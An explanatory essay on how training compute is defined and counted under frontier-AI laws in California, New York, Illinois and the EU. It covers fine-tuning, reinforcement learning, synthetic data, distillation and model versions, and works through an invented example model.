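# What counts as training compute in legal definitions of frontier AI models

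## How training compute is counted and why laws use it

Several laws on artificial intelligence apply to a model only if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a threshold. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations for what their statutes call a frontier model. The European Union sets it at 10^25 for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the category subject to its heaviest duties. Calculating the total is difficult because a current model is the product of a chain of separate computations, some of which train or run other models, and the total depends on which of them are counted.

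### What a FLOP is

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or very small values. People often confuse FLOP, which measures the total amount of work, with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, convert one into the other for a single chip. An Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed amounts to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000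 of these chips running at peak speed, and reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000.

Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they calculate faster with the shorter formats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, regardless of the number of bits. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 therefore finishes training sooner but does not lower the operation count.

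### Why legislators chose a count of operations

A regulator who wants safeguards in place before a model's release needs a measure that is available before then. According to Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the compute threshold, because they plan training carefully and allocate computing resources up front. Most other measures, such as test results and user counts, are available only after the model has been built or released. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

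Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, counting only the final large run and excluding staff. A threshold at that level exempts universities and small firms without having to define a small firm. After vetoing an earlier bill, California's governor convened a working group on frontier models. The group warned that criteria based on the developer, such as headcount, could miss important players, and it thought training compute might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

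Laws use training compute mainly because it is a rough indicator of a model's capability, but this reason is also the most open to dispute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which more training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows this pattern across 231 language models. But loss is only indirectly related to risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with the ability to do tasks, and ability with risk, and Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect. They would use a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

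In Recital 111 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators describe cumulative compute only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and provide for adjusting the threshold over time. The European Commission also accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, but values it because it combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data into one number, which avoids the need for two separate thresholds.

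A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, however. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, so models just over a given threshold become steadily more capable. Rising budgets also push more models over the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A threshold can also miss dangerous specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a large language model, and a narrow system of that size could still be dangerous in biology or chemistry.

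### The making of a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Like other language models, it consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, and it reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, the computer runs the text through the parameters, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Writing text takes only forward passes, and this difference affects all the figures below.

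In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token. Each token requires a forward and a backward pass. This produces a base model, which writes fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in a 2025 essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind that pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act.

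Everything after pre-training is post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. This involves the same passes as pre-training but far fewer tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues estimate about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning against 3.8 × 10^25 of pre-training, or roughly 1 per cent. In 2024, Heim and Koessler gave proportions like this as one reason to count only pre-training. They also pointed out that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so its compute would have to be measured again each time.

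Reinforcement learning has since weakened the argument from size. The developer sets the model a task, such as a mathematics problem, and the model writes multiple attempts, known as rollouts. A program or a separate reward model scores them, and training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process uses compute for forward passes to write the rollouts, and for forward and backward passes to learn from them. A reward model adds forward passes for scoring, as well as the compute used to train it. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent.

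Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and thought it could soon make up most of the total. That rate cannot last long, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. Even so, developers can no longer assume that this stage is small enough to leave out of the count.

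Synthetic data is training text that an AI model generates. It requires operations at two stages, because the generating model runs forward passes to produce the text and the new model runs forward and backward passes to learn from it. Developers may also generate far more text than they keep. Epoch AI estimates that for Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute, and calls this a relatively extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated the data.

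Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the strict form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. In a looser form, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, so distillation overlaps with the use of synthetic data. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. According to Epoch AI, distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run the teacher's forward passes, and train the student. Training the teacher often takes the most compute, and it may have happened long ago or at another firm.

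An operation adds more capability at some stages of training than at others. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1, its first reasoning model, from GPT-4o with additional compute equal to less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. In its strongest setting, o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because some of the gain comes from o1 using more compute when it answers, and because OpenAI has never published the compute figures. Still, Epoch AI judges that using the same number of operations for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

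Pre-training still appears to matter. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers pre-trained models of ten sizes on records of games and tested them on puzzles. At every size, more pre-training gave better results, and the stronger base models kept their lead after fine-tuning. The largest run used 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 150,000 times less than the EU's threshold, so the results are at most suggestive for models of the size that the laws address. They are consistent with the view of Erben and colleagues that later techniques need a foundation of enough pre-training. Counting only pre-training compute misses a growing part of what makes a model capable, while adding up compute from all stages gives equal weight to operations with very different effects. There is no agreed way to weight these operations, and the legal thresholds are unweighted counts.

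### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers estimate the number of training operations rather than counting them one at a time. They base the estimate on either the design of the model or the use of the hardware.

The estimate by architecture starts from one parameter and one token. In the forward pass the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass involves two calculations of the same kind. One finds how the error depends on the parameter, so that training can adjust it. The other finds how the error depends on the incoming number, so that the computer can carry the error back to the layer before. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, hence 4 operations, and 6 for the two passes together. Over the whole of training:

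training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Generating text needs no backward pass:

compute for generation ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters unchanged while they train the rest. Erben and colleagues explain that a frozen parameter requires 4 operations per token instead of 6 because the computer can skip the calculation that would have adjusted it.

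The formula is an approximation for large language models of the usual design, and it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. Mixture-of-experts models, which are also common, contain many sub-networks but send each token through only a few. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the parameters that are active for a given token, since the others do no arithmetic. A developer who used the total parameter count in the formula would overstate the model's compute, perhaps several times over.

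For a small worked case, the European Commission takes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The estimate by hardware ignores the design of the model and asks what the chips did:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet for the number format in use. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. In language model training it is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

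The European Commission applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, which is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. It assumes a rounded peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent:

(7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The same formula can be used to check the prices above. Heim and Koessler assumed $1.80 an hour for an H100, the A100's successor, with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format. At that rate, $7 million buys about 3.9 million hours, which is enough for 10^25 operations only if the chips sustain about 70 per cent of their peak. At a more typical 40 per cent, the cost is about $12.5 million. The dollar figures are therefore on the low side, but the point about cost still holds.

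A developer can use the architecture formula before training starts and can apply it to one stage at a time. The hardware formula counts everything that ran on the chips, including work that the architecture formula leaves out, but it cannot separate different kinds of operations that run on the same machine. It also cannot measure computation on somebody else's hardware, such as a teacher model that the developer reaches over the internet. The two formulas rarely give exactly the same figure, and the Commission accepts either within a margin of error.

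### The example model

An invented model can show how each decision about counting affects the total. It is a reasoning model roughly at the scale where the thresholds begin to matter, and its history has five parts.

| Line | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | The developer trained a model with 400 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | The model wrote 10 trillion rollout tokens, and the developer used all of them for updates |
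| Synthetic text | A teacher with 1 trillion active parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens; the developer kept 1 trillion, which are part of the 25 trillion |
| Teacher's pre-training | The teacher itself learnt from 30 trillion tokens |
| Abandoned branch | The developer spent 1 × 10^25 FLOP on a branch of pre-training and then dropped it |

The pre-training line follows from the architecture formula:

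6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H100 chips would need about 87 days for this, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for a large run. The figure includes the compute used to train on the trillion synthetic tokens that the developer kept, but not the compute used to generate them or the four trillion that the developer discarded.

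Pre-training alone puts the model at six times the EU's threshold, so the model exceeds it whichever other lines are counted. Pre-training falls 4.0 × 10^25 short of the American states' threshold of 10^26. The remaining lines describe real computation, but whether they close that gap depends first on which of them the law counts.

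## What the legal texts say

In 2025, California enacted a sentence defining what counts as training compute, and New York and Illinois copied it. The European Union uses different wording. Its definition consists of a phrase in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a recital that expands on the phrase, and guidelines that give the European Commission's interpretation of both. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

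### Where the American wording came from

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. It left the Department of Commerce to define those models, with a placeholder definition applying until the department did so. According to the paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the placeholder covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold, which has no equivalent in the state laws, might have covered some of the small specialised models that a general threshold misses.

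The placeholder definition had no rule for counting operations. If a developer pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, the model would pass the 10^26 threshold only if fine-tuning counted, and the definition left that unclear. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A few days earlier, the Commerce Department had published an export rule on model weights (a model's trained parameters) that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The department abandoned that rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply.

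In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The version that passed the state Senate in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that amount in 2024. The final version replaced the performance test with a cost test, so a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices.

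SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuned models. The developer had to start from a model the bill already covered and fine-tune it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, gives the same number of operations without the cost condition. The model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would probably not have been covered, because its pre-training was too small and the fine-tuning test applied only to models that were already covered. California's next bill closed this gap by counting both amounts toward one total.

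### California's counting sentence

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to foundation models, which have broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A frontier model is a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations closes a small loophole, because chips can also do some AI arithmetic in whole numbers. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act refers only to floating-point operations.

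The next sentence of the definition, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces from the state's code, specifies computing that must be counted. The quantity "shall include computing for the original training run". Computing for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" must be added to it. The sentence closes with a limit, which refers to what "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

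This settles the point that the executive order left open. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the same total as pre-training, so the example model's reinforcement learning is added to its 6.0 × 10^25 operations of pre-training. The text sets no end date for "subsequent" training, so a developer who continues training a model after release adds to its total, and a model that starts below the threshold could cross it a year later.

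The Act does not define "material". Because the list ends with "other material modifications", fine-tuning and reinforcement learning appear in it as examples of material modifications. A developer could therefore argue that a very light round of fine-tuning is not material and does not count. Such a small stage would rarely determine whether a model passes 10^26, but the argument could matter if a developer made dozens of small updates and treated each one as immaterial.

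Summaries of the law often omit that only modifications applied by the developer count. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, refers to modifications "applied to the model", without specifying by whom. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the total as "cumulative compute", which is close to the EU's term but does not appear in California's definition. A reader who relied on either summary might include fine-tuning by any firm at any time in the total.

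Even in the full text, it is uncertain how much of the list the closing words limit. The better reading is that they limit every item, so the list does not cover fine-tuning by a different firm. American courts apply closing words to a whole list when the words fit every item equally well. These do, because a developer applies fine-tuning to a model in the same sense as any other modification. The word "other" also ties the items together. However, courts often apply closing words only to the last item, under the last-antecedent rule. On that reading, the limit would cover "other material modifications" but not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and anyone's fine-tuning would count.

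### Who counts as a developer

A model's total training compute determines whether it is a frontier model, but the duties fall on people and companies. California law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power on it to exceed the threshold. Because intended use counts, the law covers a developer from the start of a training run, before the run has crossed the threshold.

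Under the same wording, many firms that adapt other companies' models are not frontier developers. Suppose a start-up takes a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 of its own. The result may well be a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards its total. But the start-up itself used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it does not meet the definition of a frontier developer.

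A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue affects a developer's duties but not how its training compute is counted, so a company with no revenue can still be a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A large one must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send summaries of its risk assessments for models in internal use to the state.

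The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last week of the bill's passage, shows how legislators narrowed these definitions. They raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold. They also took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department could recommend wording on synthetic data, for example, but legislators would have to pass a new law to make it binding.

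### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version used a threshold of 10^26 operations together with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes for legislators to pass in the new year. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the amending bill appeared on 6 January 2026 and that the governor signed it on 27 March. Commentary from December 2025, such as a summary on JD Supra, describes the text before these amendments.

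*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate's print of the amendment, replaces the original article. Its definition of a frontier model uses California's sentence on how to count compute, changing only the cross-reference. The amendment drops the cost condition and a clause on models made by distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test. The new Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

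Unlike California's law, the New York Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to make rules to implement the article "as needed". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a regulation can clarify or interpret a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. The office could probably issue a rule on whether generating synthetic data falls within "computing for the original training run", but it could not lower the threshold to 10^25. A New York rule would not bind California or Illinois, but courts there might find it persuasive because their statutes contain the same sentence.

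Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its sentence on what counts as training compute matches California's. Its definition of a frontier developer covers a person who trains a frontier model, or begins to, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits California's separate requirement about how much computing power that person has used or intends to use.

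A draft from two months earlier would have made the position of downstream firms clearer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, the developer of a frontier model would not have become responsible for "a modified or derivative version" made by an unaffiliated person. That person would have counted as a frontier developer only by meeting the definition for the new version. The enacted text has neither provision. The start-up with 10^22 operations of fine-tuning can still argue that it did not train the model with computing power on the required scale, but it has less explicit wording to rely on than it would in California or New York.

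New York and Illinois also define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This could matter when several firms share the training, because the counting sentence depends on what "the developer" does. A regulator could treat two companies acting in concert as one developer and add together the compute used for their modifications.

### The draft in Congress

A federal law might displace all three state laws. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They had not yet introduced it as a bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations. Unlike the state laws, the draft also sets a revenue threshold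 of $50 million even for ordinary frontier developers, so it would not cover a young company with no revenue.

The draft could also define "material", which the states left undefined. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte lists "material modification" among the defined terms but does not give the definition. The Secretary of Commerce would have power to set criteria for when a modification is material. For three years, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. During those years, the states' sentence on which compute counts would have little practical effect, however courts had interpreted it.

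### The European Union's three layers

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A model with these capabilities is classified as having systemic risk. The word "cumulative" indicates a sum over more than one stage, but the Article does not list the stages.

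Under Recital 111, the cumulative amount of training compute includes activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", with pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning given as examples. Reinforcement learning isn't listed but clearly fits the description, since its purpose is to make the model better at tasks. Distillation isn't listed either, and it fits less clearly. Running a teacher model to train a particular student is meant to enhance the student, but the teacher's own pre-training may not have been, especially if another firm carried it out years before.

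Under the recital, whether computation counts depends on its purpose, while the American state laws list processes that produce or change a model. The recital also counts only computation before deployment, whereas the states' "any subsequent" has no cut-off. A company that released a model and then used another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning would have to add that amount in California. Under the recital alone, it could argue that the amount came too late to count, or that the updated version is a new model with its own deployment date.

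A recital is part of a law's preamble. It does not create obligations, but courts use it to interpret the law's articles. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. A provider could therefore object that generating text is not computation "used for" a model's training, despite the recital's examples. The objection looks weak because "cumulative" and "used for" are broad enough to cover making training data. The recital therefore seems to clarify the Article without contradicting it.

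The Commission's guidelines carry less legal weight than the recital but are much more detailed, with rules for each activity that could count toward training compute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission published them on 18 July 2025, with formal adoption to follow once translations into all EU languages were ready. The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is a general-purpose model, so a small developer may need to count its training compute even if it is far below 10^25 FLOP.

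The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so the guidelines show how it intends to count training compute. Providers should expect to defend any other method. Following the guidelines is good evidence of acting reasonably, though the Court could still disagree with the Commission.

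The Commission can also amend the threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. As of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi's report. The Commission can also use delegated acts to supplement benchmarks and indicators, but it is not clear that it can use them to redefine "cumulative", so changes to the counting method are more likely to come through new guidelines.

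Under the American state laws, a foundation model at or below 10^26 is not a frontier model, however capable it is. In the EU, the presumption applies to models above 10^25, but a model below that figure can still enter the category. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the Commission may designate a model on other grounds, such as benchmark performance or number of users. Leaving a stage of training out of the count can therefore take a developer outside the state laws entirely. In the EU, the model may still come under the heavier duties by another route.

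The table below compares what the texts say about each activity. "Not listed" means that the text does not mention the activity, but this omission alone does not exclude it.

| Text | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Teacher training | Earlier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | "Original training run" listed |
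| EU: Article 51(2) and Recital 111 | Listed | Not listed, but fits the general test | Listed | Not listed | Pre-training listed |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Separate test, from 3 × 10^25 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

### Does "include" leave room for more?

The states' sentence does not mention synthetic data or distillation. Whether they count depends partly on whether "include" introduces examples or a complete list. If it introduces examples, other kinds of computing may also belong in the total. No court appears to have interpreted the sentence yet.

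In ordinary legal usage, the items listed after "include" are usually examples. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered a disability law under which an employer's standards "may include" a requirement that a worker not endanger others in the workplace. A federal agency had extended this to workers who would endanger themselves. Mario Echazabal, whom an oil refinery had turned away because of a liver condition, argued that Congress had excluded danger to oneself by naming only danger to others. The Court unanimously rejected the argument, partly because "may include" does not suggest a complete list. The decision does not bind state courts interpreting state laws, but those courts generally start from the same view of "include". "Shall include" is firmer than "may include", but "shall" makes the listed items compulsory without implying that there are no others.

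The history of the sentence also supports reading the list as open. The executive order had left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 had measured fine-tuning separately. The legislature may have written this sentence to make clear that later training counts, in which case it is weak evidence that the legislature meant to exclude everything else. An open list also suits a threshold used as a proxy for capability, because a developer can improve a model by using compute to produce better data as well as to train it more.

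However, legislators in all three states used a longer phrase when they wanted to leave no doubt that a list was open-ended. California's SB 53 lists features that a public computing cluster must "include, but not be limited to", and New York's rule-making section and Illinois's audit section have similar wording. A developer could fairly argue that the plain "include" in the counting sentence must therefore mean something narrower. But drafters are seldom so consistent, and lawyers often add "but not limited to" merely as a precaution. The California example also comes from a part of the bill on a different subject.

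The items in the list provide a better argument for a narrow reading. The original run produces the model's parameters, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change them. Courts commonly read a general term in light of the specific ones beside it, so "other material modifications" probably means other ways of changing the model. Pre-training a teacher model doesn't change the new model, and neither does using the teacher to generate text. That text changes the new model only when the developer trains on it, and the count already includes the operations for that training.

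California's legislators could also have named synthetic data generation, as the EU had done in Recital 111 a year before SB 53 passed. New York removed a clause on distillation from its law, but it replaced nearly the whole text with California's, so the deletion may reflect a wish for matching laws more than a decision about distillation. The penalties give some support to the narrow reading, because courts are reluctant to penalise people under a rule they could not reasonably have foreseen. A developer in Illinois or New York can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

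On balance, "include" probably leaves the list open, but not to everything that helped to make a model good. The wording about training excludes more than "include" does. Any computing power counted must be power that the model "was trained using", and in California and New York a frontier developer must have used that power "to train the frontier model".

There is still a reasonable argument for counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, and it does not depend on the word "include". The total covers computing *for* the original training run, and a developer who has a teacher model write five trillion tokens for a planned run has, in the ordinary sense of the words, done computing for that run. The opposing argument is that a training run begins when training begins, and that preparing data is no more part of it than paying people to write the text would be. The wording can be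 read either way. Much may depend on whether the developer generated the text for that particular model or took it from a stock it already had.

The case for counting the teacher's pre-training is much weaker. The developer may have trained the teacher for its own sake or bought access to another firm's model. The student usually starts from its own parameters, so the teacher is not a "preceding foundation model" that the developer modified. Only a very broad reading of "trained using" would include the teacher's pre-training. This is the most important exclusion for the example model, because that pre-training alone would exceed 10^26 operations.

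It is also unclear whether the abandoned branch counts. The developer did this pre-training while making the model, but none of its results remain in the finished parameters. The answer depends less on the word "include" than on what the law means by "the original training run".

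## Deciding which training runs belong to the model

Every compute threshold applies to a model, so anyone calculating the total has to decide which training runs count toward that model. This is obvious for a small research model produced by a single run. Commercial developers save, copy, extend and combine their models so often that a product may depend on several runs, some of them shared with other products.

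### Why a model has no natural edge

At regular intervals during training, the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete working model that the developer can release, resume training from or use as the starting point for something else. The only difference between the final checkpoint and the others is that the developer chose to stop training there.

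Training often continues long after the initial training run. In continued pre-training, the developer returns to next-token prediction, usually with data from one field, such as computer code. Developers may also build several products, such as a general assistant and a coding model, from one base model. These products share the base model's training run but none of the training after it. Developers can also merge models of the same design by averaging their parameters. Averaging takes almost no computation, so nearly all the compute behind a merged model went into training the original models.

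When a model's error suddenly jumps during training, engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint and restart with different data or settings. Suppose the example model's pre-training had reached 10 trillion tokens, gone back to the checkpoint at 8 trillion and then continued to 25 trillion. The finished parameters would reflect 25 trillion tokens, but the chips would have processed 27 trillion. Processing the extra 2 trillion would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware formula would include this compute, but the architecture formula would omit it unless the developer added it.

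### Successive versions from one developer

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that further development by the original provider never creates a new model.

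With the lifecycle rule, the Commission answers an argument that Recital 111 left open: that an updated version is a new model with its own deployment date. The Commission also expects a provider below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute throughout the lifecycle, so in its view training after release can take a model over 10^25. The recital still refers only to computation before deployment, and a provider could ask the Court of Justice to follow the recital instead.

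If a developer pre-trains a base model with 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP and releases three versions of it, the total training compute for version 3 depends on which checkpoint that version starts from.

| Stage | Compute added | Total if each version starts from the one before | Total if version 3 starts again from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Version 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
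| Version 2 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Version 3 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

If each version builds on the one before, version 3 exceeds the EU's threshold and the provider must notify the Commission. Because the Commission treats all three versions as one model, the heavier duties would also apply to versions 1 and 2 if they were still on sale.

If version 3 starts again from the base, its parameters contain nothing from versions 1 and 2, and the training that produced them used 9.0 × 10^24 operations. But all three versions are one model under the lifecycle rule, and taking that literally would mean adding every run, which gives 1.15 × 10^25 again. The guidelines do not deal with this case. The lower figure seems right, because the Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the work on versions 1 and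 2 contributed nothing to version 3. On this view, the provider would use the lifecycle rule to decide which documents and risk assessments to keep up to date, but would count only the training that led to the version's current parameters. A provider this close to the threshold would still be wise to raise the question with the Commission.

The broad definition can also help providers. A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extra time to the model's entire lifecycle. A provider that released version 1 in July 2025 could therefore claim the later deadline for version 3, even if it released version 3 in 2026 and that version was far more capable.

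California's law has no lifecycle rule. If every figure in the same example were ten times larger, the base model would take 7.0 × 10^25 operations. If each version builds on the last, the training compute for version 3 includes all four amounts, and the total of 1.15 × 10^26 operations makes it a frontier model. Versions 1 and 2 are not frontier models, because California's definition applies to each model separately and has no provision linking a model to its successors.

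If version 3 starts again from the base, the California total is 9.0 × 10^25. This excludes version 1's fine-tuning, which a very literal reader might include because it also modified "a preceding foundation model", namely the base. The counting sentence only explains how to measure the computing power a model "was trained using", and the developer did not use version 1's fine-tuning to train version 3.

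### Merged and reused weights

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a provider makes a model by merging or averaging existing weights, or starts training from them, the compute that trained those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total. A developer therefore cannot keep the total low by training several models separately and combining them at the end. For example, averaging the weights of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold even though neither original model does.

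The sum changes if the two models share a base. Suppose the developer pre-trained one base with 5 × 10^24 operations, fine-tuned two copies with 1 × 10^24 each and then merged them. Adding the two models' totals would again give 1.2 × 10^25, but that counts the base run twice, so the correct figure is 7 × 10^24. The guidelines include no explicit warning against double counting, though it makes little sense to count the same operations twice.

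Partial reuse is harder to measure. A developer might take only the image-interpreting component of an older model and build a new language model around it. Under the architecture formula, the developer could count a share of the old model's compute in proportion to the parameters reused. But those parameters were trained together with the rest of the old model, which is a reason to count the whole run. The guidelines refer to the compute used to train the weights that go into the new model, which fits the proportional method slightly better.

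The rule on reused weights also makes it less important to decide where a lifecycle begins. If a developer trains an old model on another 20 trillion tokens, the developer could call this a new large pre-training run and therefore a new model, but the old compute would still count because the new run started from the old weights.

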